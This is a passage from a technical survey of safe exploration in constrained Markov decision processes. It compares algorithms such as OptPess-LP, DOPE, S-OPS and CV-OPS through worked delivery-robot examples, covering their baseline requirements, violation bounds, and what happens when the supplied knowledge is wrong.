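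Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Non-Stationary Rewards and Constraints*, study what happens between these extremes. They measure change by a quantity G, called corruption. For costs, corruption is the total distance over all episodes between the actual average costs and a single fixed set of costs, chosen to make that total as small as possible. They define corruption for rewards in the same way, and G is the larger of the two. Their algorithm has regret and positive violation of order √K + G. It is an optimistic planner with confidence intervals widened to allow for data that may have come from altered costs. If G is unknown, a second procedure runs several copies of the algorithm with different guesses for G and learns which copy to follow.

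This guarantee is useful when changes are rare or brief, but less useful when a change lasts. Suppose the expected cost of a fast run rises from 0.40 to 0.50 halfway through 3,000 episodes, perhaps because the streets get busier. Whichever fixed cost one compares with, the total distance is at least 1,500 × 0.10 = 150, nearly three times √3,000. With ten times as many episodes and the same change at the midpoint, G is ten times as large, so the bound on the average violation per episode no longer shrinks towards zero.

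## How can a learner keep the constraint in every episode?

An optimistic planner breaks the constraint because it underestimates the cost of whatever it has not tried. A learner can avoid this by overestimating costs and running only policies whose overestimated cost is at most τ. But before the first episode, the overestimate is far above τ for every policy, so no policy qualifies. The learner therefore needs a baseline policy that the user already knows to be strictly safe, with an expected cost β below τ. The initial margin d = τ − β limits how much the learner can experiment.

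A learner that was only pessimistic about cost would overestimate the cost of unfamiliar actions, avoid them, and never discover which ones are acceptable. The algorithms in this section therefore also overestimate rewards, most of all where they have the least data. Liu and colleagues call this combination "optimistic pessimism in the face of uncertainty" and took it from work on constrained bandits, which are decision problems with one state and one step. An earlier algorithm, C-UCRL, also kept the constraint throughout learning, but it worked only if the transition probabilities were known in advance.

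### OptPess-LP

OptPess-LP, the algorithm that Liu and colleagues designed for learners with a baseline, keeps the same counts and averages as OptCMDP. From the number of times n that the learner has taken an action in a given state and step, it computes a width b and a raised cost c̄:

b = √(Z/n), where Z = log(16S²AHK/δ)

c̄ = ĉ + (1 + SH) · b

Here ĉ is the average observed cost, and n is set to 1 before the first visit. The 1 in the bracket covers the error in ĉ. The SH covers the error in the transition probabilities, because the true probability of each of the S possible next states may exceed its observed frequency by up to b, and the rest of the episode may cost up to H from there. The pessimistic cost of a policy, C̄(π), is its expected total c̄ if states followed the observed transition frequencies.

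Before each episode, the learner computes the pessimistic cost of the baseline. If this cost is at or above the midpoint between β and τ, the learner plays the baseline. Otherwise, it plays the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those with C̄(π) ≤ τ. It finds this policy by solving a linear program with about SAH variables.

The learner tests the baseline, which the user already knows to be safe, to find out how much room there is to explore. Once the baseline's pessimistic cost is below the midpoint, more than half of the margin d is left, so the learner can add a small probability of doing something else without exceeding τ. If it left the baseline as soon as the pessimistic cost dropped below τ, it might have almost no room to explore.

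The proof of safety compares the pessimistic cost of a policy with its true cost. For any policy π, the difference C̄(π) − C(π) is the expected sum over the H steps of

[c̄ − c] + Σₛ′ [P̂(s′) − P(s′)] · V(s′)

where c is the action's true mean cost, P̂ and P are the estimated and true probabilities of the next state, and V(s′) is the true expected cost from s′ to the end of the episode. Suppose that every average is within b of the true value. The first bracket is then at least SH · b, since an error in ĉ can use up only one of the 1 + SH widths. The sum over next states is at least −SH · b, because it has S terms, none below −H · b. Each step therefore contributes at least zero, and C̄(π) is never below C(π). A policy that passes the pessimistic test has a true expected cost of at most τ, and the only other policy the learner ever plays is the baseline.

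All the averages are within their widths, in all K episodes, with probability at least 1 − δ. Because δ covers the whole run, Z contains K and the number of states, actions and steps. Otherwise, the theorem gives no guarantee, and an algorithm with a badly wrong estimate could violate the constraint many times. The proof also assumes that the noise in observed costs and rewards has thin tails, and that the user fixes K beforehand. The user only needs to know an upper limit on β that is below τ.

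### How long the learner stays on the baseline

The delivery robot can use its cautious policy as the baseline, with β = 0.10, d = 0.10 and a midpoint of 0.15. For K = 3,000 and δ = 0.05, the amount added to each cost is about 7.6/√n. The pessimistic cost of cautious driving would fall below 0.15 only after about 23,100 cautious runs. The robot therefore uses the baseline for all 3,000 episodes, so it never violates the constraint but learns nothing about driving fast.

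If the user plans for 300,000 episodes, the added amount rises slightly to 8.7/√n, and the robot leaves the baseline after about 30,500 episodes, a tenth of the total. Because it has never driven fast, its pessimistic cost for doing so is about 8.7, although no cost can exceed 1 in this example. It may therefore drive fast in only 0.6% of episodes at first. Each fast run narrows the interval and lets the robot drive fast more often. If the observed averages stay at their true values, the probability of a fast run is about 0.15 at episode 60,000 and 0.26 at the end, compared with 1/3 for the best safe policy. The true expected cost rises toward the threshold but stays below it, reaching about 0.18.

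Much of the wait is because the formula is conservative. A single test at 95% confidence would need about 600 runs to show that a policy with an observed cost of 0.10 has a true cost below 0.15. OptPess-LP needs intervals that hold for every action in every episode, and it adds a correction for unknown transitions that this one-step problem doesn't need.

Liu and colleagues bound the length of the baseline phase with a counting argument. In every episode in which the baseline fails its test, the learner overestimates the baseline's cost by at least d/2, so over N such episodes the total overestimate is at least Nd/2. But each of these episodes supplies data about the baseline, so the total grows only like √N. N is therefore at most of order 1/d². For margins up to 1, the full bound is of order H⁴S³A/d², ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving the margin quadruples it.

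The reward bonus has to be large for a related reason. The best safe policy π⋆ often fails the pessimistic test at first, so the learner can play only a mixture of it with the baseline. If the learner overestimates the cost of π⋆ by Δ, the mixture can give π⋆ a weight of at least d/(d + 2Δ). For the robot at the end of the baseline phase, Δ is about 2.8 and this weight is less than 2%, so the mixture earns little more than the baseline. To make sure the learner still looks for such a mixture, OptPess-LP adds b to each reward, multiplied by a factor that contains the term 4H(1 + SH)/d. The robot adds 82b, so it estimates the reward of its first fast run at around 358. The bonus doesn't affect safety, because the pessimistic test limits what the learner may play regardless of the rewards it expects.

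### DOPE

Bura and colleagues implemented OptPess-LP, which Liu and colleagues had published without experiments, and found that it kept choosing the baseline for very long stretches. Like OptPess-LP, their own algorithm, DOPE (Doubly Optimistic and Pessimistic Exploration), raises both costs and rewards. But while OptPess-LP plans with the observed averages for the transitions, DOPE picks the most favourable plausible transitions together with the policy, as OptCMDP does. This again requires the larger linear program.

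Choosing favourable transitions could undo the pessimism about costs, so DOPE includes a correction in the cost of each action:

c̄ = ĉ + b_c + H · b_P

where b_c is the width of the cost interval and b_P is the sum of the widths for all possible next states. Take the policy that DOPE picks, and let e be the expected total of H · b_P along its route. The program requires the expected cost under the favourable transitions to be at most τ − e. The proof then shows that the cost under the true transitions can be higher by at most e. The total is at most τ, so optimism about transitions doesn't make the policy unsafe.

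The program may have no solution at first, so DOPE plays the baseline for a fixed number of episodes K₀, of order H⁴S²A/d², before switching to the program. This bound is smaller than the one for OptPess-LP by a factor of S. Bura and colleagues prove that every policy is safe with probability at least 1 − 5δ if the user knows a strictly safe baseline and its expected cost.

They tested the algorithm in three simulated environments, with 20 random runs in each:

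| Environment | Size | Costly choice | Steps H | Threshold τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three states in a circle | 3 states, 2 actions | staying put instead of moving on, at a cost of 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Media streaming | buffer of up to 20 packets, 2 actions | using the fast service, at a cost of 1 | 10 | 5 |
| Inventory control | up to 6 items in stock | buying and storing goods | 7 | 3.5 |

In the streaming task, the fast service delivers a packet with probability 0.9 at each step and the slow one with probability 0.1. The learner has to keep the buffer from running empty while using the fast service in at most half of the steps on average. In the inventory task, the learner tries to maximise a week's expected revenue under a limit on expected costs.

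DOPE and OptPess-LP did not violate the constraint in any of the three environments, while OptCMDP violated it in all three. DOPE's regret grew linearly during the baseline phase and then flattened towards √K growth. OptPess-LP's regret flattened slowly in the circle task, was still high and linear in the streaming task after DOPE's had flattened, and did not reach √K growth in the inventory task within the episodes tested. OptCMDP had lower regret than DOPE in the inventory task, and its regret flattened fastest in the streaming task, as expected of a learner that may break the constraint. In the circle task, two versions of AlwaysSafe, a heuristic that derives a safe baseline from the structure of the problem, also satisfied the constraint but did not reach √K regret.

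Bura and colleagues attribute the difference to DOPE's second use of optimism. The widths of the intervals probably matter at least as much, since the midpoint test in OptPess-LP depends only on the baseline's pessimistic cost, not on rewards. Suppose that in the circle task the baseline's expected cost is a fifth of the threshold, the user plans for a million episodes, and δ is 0.05. OptPess-LP then can't leave the baseline before about 219,000 episodes, even if every episode visits the same state and action at each step. Under the same best-case assumption, the baseline satisfies DOPE's constraint after about 5,700 episodes. DOPE's transition intervals depend on the observed variance, which is zero in this task because every action has a deterministic outcome, so they shrink like 1/n instead of 1/√n.

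The experiments show that DOPE can learn in small problems with its theoretical constants. But the researchers obtained the baselines by solving each problem with a tighter threshold, which requires knowing the environment. The paper gives the baseline's cost as a tenth of the threshold in some places and a fifth in others. Less conservative baselines gave slightly lower regret.

### DOPE+

The correction H · b_P in DOPE assumes that a wrong prediction of the next state may change the future cost by as much as H at every step. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism*, showed that this can't happen at every step of an episode. Their argument uses the variance of the future cost, which measures how much that cost depends on where the next action leads. This variance can be as large as H² at one step, so bounding each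 step separately gives H³ over H steps. However, the variances at each step are parts of the variance of the total cost, which cannot exceed H² when the total is between 0 and H. Yu and colleagues prove that the expected sum of these variances is at most 2H².

DOPE+ adds a correction based on this result to DOPE. This reduces the factor in front of the main interval width from order H to order √H and shortens the baseline phase to order H³S²A/d². Every policy is safe with probability at least 1 − 14δ, but the user must again know a strictly safe baseline and its cost.

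Yu and colleagues also found a minor gap in the analysis of DOPE. Bura and colleagues' proof that the linear program has a solution in every episode after K₀ requires corrections that never increase. But DOPE's corrections can increase, because new data may raise the estimated variance of a transition. Yu and colleagues fixed this with a slightly larger correction that depends only on the number of visits.

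They compared the two algorithms on a three-state problem with H = 30, a threshold of 18 and a baseline limit of 15, over 200,000 episodes and five random seeds. DOPE+ had lower regret, and neither algorithm violated the constraint. However, they counted regret and violation only once each algorithm's program had a solution, so the comparison leaves out the baseline phase. With the theorem's constants, the correction for each step in this problem contains a term of about 39 billion divided by the number of visits. After 200,000 visits, that term is still close to 200,000, while the threshold for the whole episode is 18. Either the experiment used smaller constants or the baseline phase was far longer than the part shown. The advantage of DOPE+ in a real run of moderate length is therefore unproven.

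### Mixing with the baseline

A learner that knows the baseline's cost can start exploring in the first episode. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm, S-OPS, that does this in a setting where rewards may change arbitrarily from one episode to the next, while mean costs and transitions stay the same.

S-OPS first computes a new policy without any pessimism. It updates the previous policy towards higher reward and keeps it within the set of policies that look safe on optimistic cost estimates. Then it calculates an upper bound w on the new policy's expected cost. For each state and action, it multiplies the top of the cost interval by the highest probability with which the policy could reach that pair under any plausible transitions. It adds up the products and caps the sum at H, since no episode can cost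 more. If w is at or below τ, the learner plays the new policy. If w is higher, the learner flips a biased coin before the episode and plays the baseline with probability

(w − τ)/(w − β)

and the new policy otherwise.

This probability makes the weighted average of β and w exactly τ. The true cost of the new policy is at most w, so the true expected cost of choosing by coin flip is at most τ. The new policy is chosen with the remaining probability, d/(w − β), which increases as the margin d grows or the upper bound w falls.

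Suppose that the robot's new policy is to drive fast, at a true expected cost of 0.40:

| Baseline cost β | Upper bound w | Share of fast runs | True expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1 | 1/9 | 0.133 |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 1/4 | 0.175 |
| 0.10 | 0.4 | 1/3 | 0.200 |
| 0.19 | 1 | 1.2% | 0.193 |

With no data, w is 1, and the robot can still drive fast in one episode out of nine. That would be about 333 fast runs in the 3,000 episodes during which OptPess-LP runs only the baseline. S-OPS can start this early because it assumes the given value of β is correct, while OptPess-LP re-estimates the baseline's cost from data before it tries anything else. The share never falls below its initial value of d/(H − β), and Stradi and colleagues use this to show that the learner collects enough data about new policies.

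The bound w improves slowly. For K = 3,000 and δ = 0.05, it stays at 1 until the robot has made roughly 130 fast runs, and lowering it to 0.5 would take about 4,700. The method also depends strongly on the baseline, as the last row of the table shows. A baseline with a cost of 0.19 is safe, but it leaves so little margin that the robot tries fast driving only about once in 81 episodes.

Trusting β is also risky. Suppose the user believes that the cautious policy costs 0.10 when it costs 0.15. Once w reaches 0.4, the robot drives fast in a third of episodes, and its expected cost is 0.233. The constraint then fails in every episode, however much data the robot has. The same mistake wouldn't make OptPess-LP unsafe, because it tests a new policy by comparing the pessimistic cost with τ, without using β. The mistake would only lower the midpoint and prolong the baseline phase. In DOPE, an understated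 β makes K₀ too small, so the program may have no solution when the learner first needs one.

Stradi and colleagues argue that the assumption is often realistic, since many applications have a "do-nothing" policy that violates no constraint. This is plausible for a delivery robot, which can stay in its garage, but less so for a patient under anaesthesia or a power grid, where doing nothing can cause harm. In those cases, the user would have to measure the constraint cost of current practice.

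### What happens in a single run

Like the coin policy described earlier, S-OPS satisfies zero violation because its guarantee averages over both outcomes of the coin flip. After the flip, the robot follows either the cautious policy or the fast one for the entire episode. At first, in one episode out of nine, it follows a policy whose expected cost is twice the threshold, and an observer who saw the coin would know which episodes these were.

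Randomising at each step instead doesn't remove this exposure. Liu and colleagues rely on a standard result that for any coin flip between two policies, there is a single policy that randomises at each step and reaches every state and action as often as the coin flip does, so its expected cost is the same. OptPess-LP and DOPE often play policies of this kind, because solving a constrained linear program usually gives a random policy. In a problem with one decision, like the robot's, the two forms of randomness are identical.

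If every policy the learner actually follows must be safe, it cannot mix in any policy not yet proved safe. The robot could then never drive fast, and it could not improve on the cautious policy. Larger problems may have other policies that are safe on their own, and a learner could restrict itself to those whose pessimistic costs had fallen below τ. It would have to find them using only data from policies that were already safe.

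### The price of a small failure probability

The guarantees also differ in how the total chance of failure depends on δ. The table gives the δ needed for 95% confidence that all policies are safe. Its last column gives the bounds on the baseline phase for 100 states, 10 actions, 20 steps and a margin of 1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Algorithm | Every policy is safe with probability at least | δ for 95% | Order of the baseline phase | Example |
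|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | 1 − δ | 0.05 | H⁴S³A/d² | 1.6 trillion episodes |
| DOPE | 1 − 5δ | 0.01 | H⁴S²A/d² | 16 billion |
| DOPE+ | 1 − 14δ | 0.0036 | H³S²A/d² | 800 million |
| S-OPS | 1 − 5δ | 0.01 | none | 0 |

In their experiment, Yu and colleagues set δ to 0.01, which gives a guarantee of only 86%. A much smaller δ would lengthen the baseline phase only modestly, because δ appears only inside logarithms. For the robot's run of 300,000 episodes with OptPess-LP, lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.0005 lengthens that phase by about a quarter.

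A more serious limitation is that none of the three figures in the example column is of any use for training on real streets, although they are upper bounds and a particular problem may need far fewer episodes. S-OPS avoids a separate baseline phase, but its upper bound w can stay at the maximum H for a very long time in a problem of this size. Until w falls, the new policy's share stays at d/(H − β).

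### Larger state spaces

All four algorithms keep a separate record for every state. A robot with a camera will almost never see the same image twice, so its visit counts would stay near zero and its pessimistic cost estimates would stay high.

Linear CMDPs are one way around this. In a linear CMDP, known features φ(s, a) describe each state-action pair, and the transition probabilities, rewards and costs are all linear functions of these features. Data about one state reduce the uncertainty about others with similar features. The width of a confidence interval depends on how well earlier data cover the features, so even a state the learner has never visited can have a narrow one. If every pair has its own feature, the widths shrink like 1/√n, as in the tabular case.

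Kitamura and colleagues achieved zero violation in this setting with a single constraint. Their algorithm needs a strictly safe baseline, and the number of episodes in which it falls back on that baseline grows only logarithmically with K. Its computing time depends on the number of features, not the number of states. Earlier algorithms for linear CMDPs either violated the constraint or needed computing time that grew exponentially.

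Judging by the small-scale algorithms, the number of baseline runs should grow logarithmically with K, because the learner needs the baseline only while its own estimates are too uncertain, and K affects that uncertainty only through logarithms. When the robot's run with OptPess-LP was made 100 times as long, the baseline phase it needed grew by only about a third, from 23,100 to 30,500 episodes. The difficult assumption is that the true costs are linear in the features. If they aren't, the intervals may not contain the true values, and the proof of safety no longer applies.

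### Small steps behind a barrier

A learner can also start from the baseline and improve it gradually, with steps too small to reach the threshold. The log barrier, a device from constrained optimisation, makes this systematic. The learner maximises

R(π) + μ · log(τ − C(π))

where μ is a small positive number. The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the expected cost approaches τ, so a policy close to the threshold scores very badly.

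If the robot drives fast with probability p, the gap between its expected cost and the threshold is 0.10 − 0.30p. The barrier objective is highest where this gap equals μ/2. With μ = 0.02, the gap is 0.01, so the robot drives fast in 30% of episodes and earns an expected reward of 0.48, compared with 0.50 for the best safe policy. In any CMDP with one constraint, the policy that maximises the barrier objective earns at most μ less expected reward than the best safe policy.

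The barrier also puts a weight on cost, equal to μ divided by the gap. At the robot's final policy this weight is 0.02/0.01 = 2, which equals the correct Lagrange multiplier. The weight rises as the gap shrinks, while the policy is still safe, whereas a primal-dual method raises its multiplier after it observes a violation.

The barrier alone doesn't guarantee safety during learning, since a large step could push the cost past the threshold. The learner has to limit each step so that the cost can't rise by more than, say, half the remaining gap. To calculate this limit, it must know how quickly the expected cost can change with the policy's parameters. It also needs a strictly safe starting policy and cost estimates whose errors are small relative to the gap. To keep the total failure probability over M steps to at most δ, it can allow each step's estimates to fail with probability at most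 δ/M.

The robot needs more episodes to estimate its expected cost accurately when the policy is near the threshold. With an unchanged policy, estimating this cost to within half of the gap with 99% confidence takes about 3,700 episodes at a gap of 0.05 and about 92,000 at a gap of 0.01. A user can reduce the number of episodes by choosing a larger μ, which keeps the policy further from the threshold but sacrifices some reward.

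The safety argument doesn't depend on where the reward estimates come from. A learner could infer rewards from human judgements about which of two runs was better, and errors in those judgements would make the policy less useful but not unsafe. If people also judged the costs, their errors would affect safety, so the learner would have to include them in its estimate of the gap.

The method doesn't need a record for every state, so in principle it can train a neural network. But keeping the steps small enough requires a reliable bound on how much a change in the parameters can raise the expected cost, and for a large network researchers usually don't have one.

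## What if no safe policy is known at the start?

OptPess-LP, DOPE and S-OPS all start from a policy that the user knows to be safe. Suppose instead that the delivery robot has two driving modes, A and B. One is cautious, with an expected cost of 0.10, and the other is fast, with an expected cost of 0.40, but nobody recorded which is which. The threshold is 0.20. If A is the cautious mode, a policy that chooses A with probability p has an expected cost of 0.40 − 0.30p, so it is safe only if p is at least 2/3. If B is the cautious mode, the same policy has an expected cost of 0.10 + 0.30p, so it is safe only if p is at most 1/3. No value of p satisfies both conditions.

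Before the first episode the robot has no data, so it has to choose p without knowing which environment it is in, and every choice is unsafe in at least one of them. Even if it draws p at random, its failure probabilities in the two environments add up to at least 1, so one of them is at least 1/2. No learner can therefore guarantee zero violation in both environments with a δ below 1/2. The same holds whenever the user cannot rule out two environments that have no safe policy in common.

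Researchers usually state this conclusion without giving the argument. Bura and colleagues remark that a known safe policy is necessary because the constraint must always hold. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, Xiong, Du and Huang (2023) make the same point about an agent that starts with no knowledge of its environment. Stradi and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Bernasconi and colleagues that, for problems with a single state and step, no algorithm can combine sublinear regret with safety in every episode without further assumptions.

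If the fast mode had a cost of only 0.30, however, a fair coin toss between A and B would have an expected cost of exactly 0.20 in both environments, and the robot could start safely without knowing which mode is which. Any knowledge that rules out enough environments can therefore replace a baseline, whether it comes from human drivers' logs or simulator tests.

The argument also concerns only the first episode, so it doesn't imply that a learner needs many unsafe ones. If the cost counts collisions, about two dozen runs in mode A are enough to tell a 10% collision rate from a 40% one with 95% confidence. If the rate is 40%, these runs add 24 × 0.20 = 4.8 to the positive violation. The general algorithms, which cannot assume that only two environments are possible, have far larger bounds.

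### A threshold that starts too low

OptPess-PrimalDual, which Liu and colleagues published alongside OptPess-LP, does not require a known safe policy. The user only has to supply a cost β below τ that some policy achieves. Here d = τ − β is the margin of that policy.

The algorithm is a primal-dual method with a lowered threshold. In episode k, it aims for an expected cost of at most τ − εₖ, where

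εₖ = 5H²√(S³A) · (log(k/δ′) + 1) / √(k · log(k/δ′)), with δ′ = δ/(16S²AH)

This safety allowance shrinks roughly like √(log k / k) and is the only pessimistic part of the method. The rest works much like OptDual-CMDP, but the learner changes the multiplier by C̃(πₖ) + εₖ − τ after each episode.

Adding up the multiplier updates shows that the signed violation after K episodes is at most

estimation error + λ after K episodes − (ε₁ + … + ε_K)

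Liu and colleagues prove that the main part of the estimation error is at most 8H²√(S³AK · log(K/δ′)). They chose the allowances to add up to about the same expression with 10 in place of 8. The surplus is large enough to cover the multiplier, which also grows like √K but without the factors for states and actions. The terms that grow with K therefore cancel, leaving a constant.

That constant is large because the allowance εₖ starts far above the margin d. Until εₖ falls below d, the lowered threshold may be impossible for any policy to meet. The proof allows for a violation of up to H − τ in every episode until εₖ is at most d/2, which takes on the order of H⁴S³A/d² episodes, ignoring logarithms. For the robot with δ = 0.05, the allowance starts at about 21 and reaches 0.05 after about 430,000 episodes, so the leading term of the bound is 430,000 × 0.8 = 344,000. Even if the robot drove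 fast in every episode, it would need 1.7 million episodes to accumulate that much violation.

The bound also covers only signed violation, and for the robot, safe episodes have to offset unsafe ones. OptPess-PrimalDual picks one best action in each state, so the robot is either always fast or always cautious within an episode. Its regret grows only like √K, so its average reward must approach 0.5, which requires a fast run in about a third of episodes. Each fast run exceeds the threshold by 0.20, so the positive violation grows like K/15 while the signed violation stays bounded. The robot would therefore keep violating the constraint for as long as it ran, although Liu and colleagues write that the algorithm violates constraints "during initial episodes".

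### Searching for a safe policy first

Stradi and colleagues use an algorithm called CV-OPS to limit unsafe episodes to an initial phase. CV-OPS assumes only that a strictly safe policy exists. It first searches for such a policy, then runs S-OPS with the policy it finds as the baseline.

Two learning algorithms carry out the search. One chooses a policy for each episode to keep the weighted excess cost low, while the other shifts the weights towards whichever constraint has the largest excess. With a single constraint, the search minimises cost and ignores reward. After each episode, the learner adds up how far the observed costs have stayed below the threshold. It stops once this total exceeds, by a margin, what sampling error and the two algorithms' regret could explain.

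As the search finds safer policies, the total grows like ρt, where ρ is the Slater margin and t is the number of search episodes. The search ends when the total passes a limit that grows only a little faster than √t, so it ends eventually, and the learner doesn't need to know ρ.

The new baseline is a random draw from all the policies played during the search. The learner estimates its margin by taking the average observed margin and subtracting a correction for sampling error. Stradi and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this estimate is no larger than the true margin and at least ρ/2. S-OPS can then keep every later episode safe in expected cost, though individual draws may still be unsafe policies from early in the search. The robot's new baseline has a margin of at least 0.05, which allows up to one in six of its runs to be fast.

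All the violation happens during the search, so the positive violation is at most H times the length of the search. The proven limit on that length is proportional to 1/ρ⁴, so halving the margin ρ multiplies the limit by 16. Stradi and colleagues note that the dependence would fall to 1/ρ² if the search algorithm's regret bound had no logarithmic factor. For the robot with δ = 0.05, even without the terms for the two algorithms' regret, the limit is about 9 billion episodes with 1/ρ⁴ and 96,000 with 1/ρ². Even if the robot happened to drive cautiously throughout the search, it would need about 38,000 episodes to satisfy the part of the stopping rule that covers sampling error.

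*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same search for tasks with several rewards, such as delivery speed and energy use. The user sets weights for these rewards, and the learner looks for a safe policy that suits them. The policy must also be one where no other safe policy does better on one reward without doing worse on another.

A learner with no baseline starts with an estimation phase, in which it looks for a strictly safe policy and estimates that policy's cost. Any episode in this phase may be unsafe. In the learning phase that follows, it mixes new policies with the one it found, as S-OPS does, and with high probability every policy is safe. By keeping the logarithms in the calculation, Li and colleagues limit the estimation phase to order (H⁴S²A + nH²)/ρ² episodes, where n is the number of constraints and further logarithmic factors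 are omitted. The positive violation is at most H times the number of episodes in this phase. The result holds only if the run is long enough for the estimation phase to finish.

One version of their algorithm explores before the user has chosen any weights. It can then compute a safe policy for each new set of weights from the data it collected, so the user can change the weights without running more episodes.

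The table compares the initial phases, again for 100 states, 10 actions, 20 steps and a margin of 1, ignoring constants and logarithms. The CV-OPS figure is based on the search algorithm that both papers suggest.

| Algorithm | Must know in advance | Violation that stays bounded | Order of the initial phase | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-PrimalDual | a cost β < τ that some policy achieves | signed | H⁴S³A/d² | 1.6 trillion episodes |
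| CV-OPS | that a strictly safe policy exists | positive | H⁸S⁴A²/ρ⁴ | 260 quintillion |
| Li and colleagues, no baseline | that a strictly safe policy exists | positive | (H⁴S²A + nH²)/ρ² | 16 billion |

"Constant violation" therefore means only that total violation eventually stops growing. For a problem of this size, none of the proven bounds limits violation in a run short enough to carry out, although the algorithms may do much better than their bounds.

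### Safe actions and traps

When the threshold applies to every step, a user can supply safe actions instead of a complete policy. Xiong, Du and Huang call a state unsafe if its mean cost exceeds the threshold, and they require the learner to avoid unsafe states altogether. A state with a low cost can still leave the learner with no safe action. For example, a robot at the top of an icy ramp may be unharmed but unable to avoid the risk of sliding into traffic. Xiong and colleagues define these potentially unsafe states by working backwards from the last step. A state is potentially unsafe if every available action might lead to an unsafe state or to another potentially unsafe one.

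If the user knows an action in each state that avoids unsafe states, the learner can use those actions as a safe baseline. Xiong and colleagues attribute this assumption to Amani and colleagues (2021), and say that Shi and colleagues (2023) assume part of the graph of states and actions is known.

The SUCBVI algorithm doesn't need a known safe policy at the start. It initially treats every state as safe and every action as harmless. As it observes high costs and dangerous transitions, it recalculates which states are traps and plans around them. If every unsafe state's cost exceeds the threshold by at least g, the algorithm's total violation is at most of order S/g + S²AH², however long it runs.

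The term S/g arises because a state that exceeds the threshold by g takes about 1/g² visits to identify, and each visit adds g to the violation. The other term accounts for transitions that the learner has not yet observed. Each of the S²AH possible combinations of state, action, step and next state can occur unexpectedly once, and this can cause violations in up to H steps. In the example with 100 states, this term is 40 million. SUCBVI cannot account for a rare accident in advance because it treats a transition as possible only after observing it.

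### Costs that vary smoothly

Knowledge about a few states can be enough if similar states have similar costs. Suppose the robot moves along a street in steps of 10 metres, and the user knows that the mean cost changes by at most 0.03 from one position to the next. If the starting position has a cost of 0.05, every position up to five steps away costs at most 0.20 and is safe to visit. If the robot then measures a cost of 0.08 at the fifth position, it can extend the safe region by another four steps. This method needs a safe starting set and a limit on how quickly costs change, but no prior data about the new positions.

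In 2016, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause introduced SafeMDP, which applies this idea to tasks with known, deterministic movements. It estimates safety with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts values at unvisited states from measurements at similar ones and gives a margin of error. The learner enters a state only if the state is very likely to be safe and the learner can get back safely. Under the method's assumptions, the learner eventually explores every state it can reach and return from in this way, up to a tolerance. Wachi, Sui and others extended the approach in 2018 to learners that also collect rewards.

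That guarantee covers only the region the learner can reach. Suppose the only route to a quiet district with twice the reward crosses a busy junction with a mean cost of 0.25. No policy that keeps every step below 0.20 can get there. The user would have to carry the robot across or supply a second safe starting point on the far side.

The robot can also get stuck when a safe route exists. If the street between the two districts has a cost of 0.18 throughout, every position on it is safe. But from a measurement of 0.18, the robot can conclude only that the next position's cost is at most 0.21, and it never goes further. It loses the same reward in every episode, so its regret grows in proportion to K. Steps of 5 metres would solve the problem here, because the upper bound on the next position's cost would be 0.195. With noisy measurements, the robot would also need enough data to keep its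 margin of error below 0.005.

A constraint on expected cost does not create this barrier. A learner with a strictly safe baseline can run any policy with a small probability, including one that crosses the junction, because the baseline's low-cost episodes offset the cost of the crossing.

### Known structure

AlwaysSafe (Simão, Jansen and Spaan, 2021) requires a model of the part of the environment that determines cost. It uses factored CMDPs, in which several variables describe each state. For a delivery robot, speed and battery charge might determine the cost, while parcels and addresses affect only the reward. If the user supplies an accurate model of speed and battery charge, the robot can calculate the expected cost of any policy based on those variables before its first drive. It can then use a safe policy as its baseline while it learns about the rest of the environment.

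Bura and colleagues note that the method has no regret guarantee. The method's main requirement may be easier to meet than it sounds, because engineers often understand what causes danger better than what produces reward.

### When the supplied knowledge is wrong

Suppose the user believes that the robot's baseline has a cost of 0.10, but its true cost is 0.25. OptPess-LP stops running the baseline only when its pessimistic cost falls below 0.15, the midpoint between the believed cost and the limit of 0.20. As long as the confidence intervals are correct, the pessimistic cost never falls below 0.25, so the robot runs the unsafe baseline in every episode. Over 3,000 episodes, its positive violation is 150.

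S-OPS also violates the constraint from the start. With no data about a new policy, it gives the baseline a weight of 8/9. If the new policy is to drive fast, the expected cost is 8/9 × 0.25 + 1/9 × 0.40 = 0.27. DOPE runs the unsafe baseline for its fixed initial phase. If its linear program then has a solution, the resulting policy is still safe with high probability, because that part of the proof doesn't rely on the baseline.

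None of these algorithms checks whether the baseline is unsafe, although the data would reveal it. A single test at 95% confidence would need about 600 runs to show that a policy with an observed cost of 0.25 has a true cost above 0.20. The learner would then need another baseline or a search like the one in CV-OPS. That search requires a strictly safe policy to exist. If none exists, the stopping rule will probably never apply, and the learner may spend the whole run on unsafe policies.

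If the baseline is safe and only its stated cost is unreliable, the learner can measure that cost. Li and colleagues have a version for this case, which runs the baseline until its average cost is clearly below the threshold and then uses an upper confidence limit as its cost. With 300,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, the robot would drive cautiously for about 7,600 episodes and then use a cost of 0.133 instead of the true 0.10. It could then start by driving fast in 7.7% of episodes, compared with 11% if it had known the exact cost. With only 3,000 episodes, it would never finish measuring. If the baseline were unsafe, the robot would probably never finish measuring either, and would keep running the baseline.

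Errors in the other kinds of knowledge can make the learner unsafe as soon as it relies on that knowledge. If the robot assumes that the cost on its street changes by at most 0.03, but the cost can jump by 0.50 at a kerb, a position the robot has certified as safe may be dangerous. If the model supplied to AlwaysSafe underestimates how quickly the battery drains, the baseline calculated from that model may be unsafe in the first episode.

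A faulty cost signal undermines every guarantee. If the robot's sensor misses half of all collisions, cautious runs have a recorded cost of 0.05 and fast runs 0.20. Driving fast in every episode then appears to satisfy the constraint, and it earns the most reward. A learner with sublinear regret will move towards that policy, and its confidence intervals will correctly show a recorded cost of 0.20. The true expected cost is 0.40, and more data from the same sensor won't reveal it.

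## How does conservative exploration protect a baseline's performance?

OptPess-LP, DOPE and S-OPS use a baseline policy to keep a separate cost under a limit. In conservative exploration, the baseline's own reward sets the limit. A company may have a policy that works tolerably well and want to look for a better one, but it can't afford to lose much income during the search. Write R₀ for the baseline's expected reward per episode, and α for the fraction of it that the company is prepared to lose. After every episode k, the policies played so far must satisfy

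R(π₁) + … + R(πₖ) ≥ (1 − α) · k · R₀

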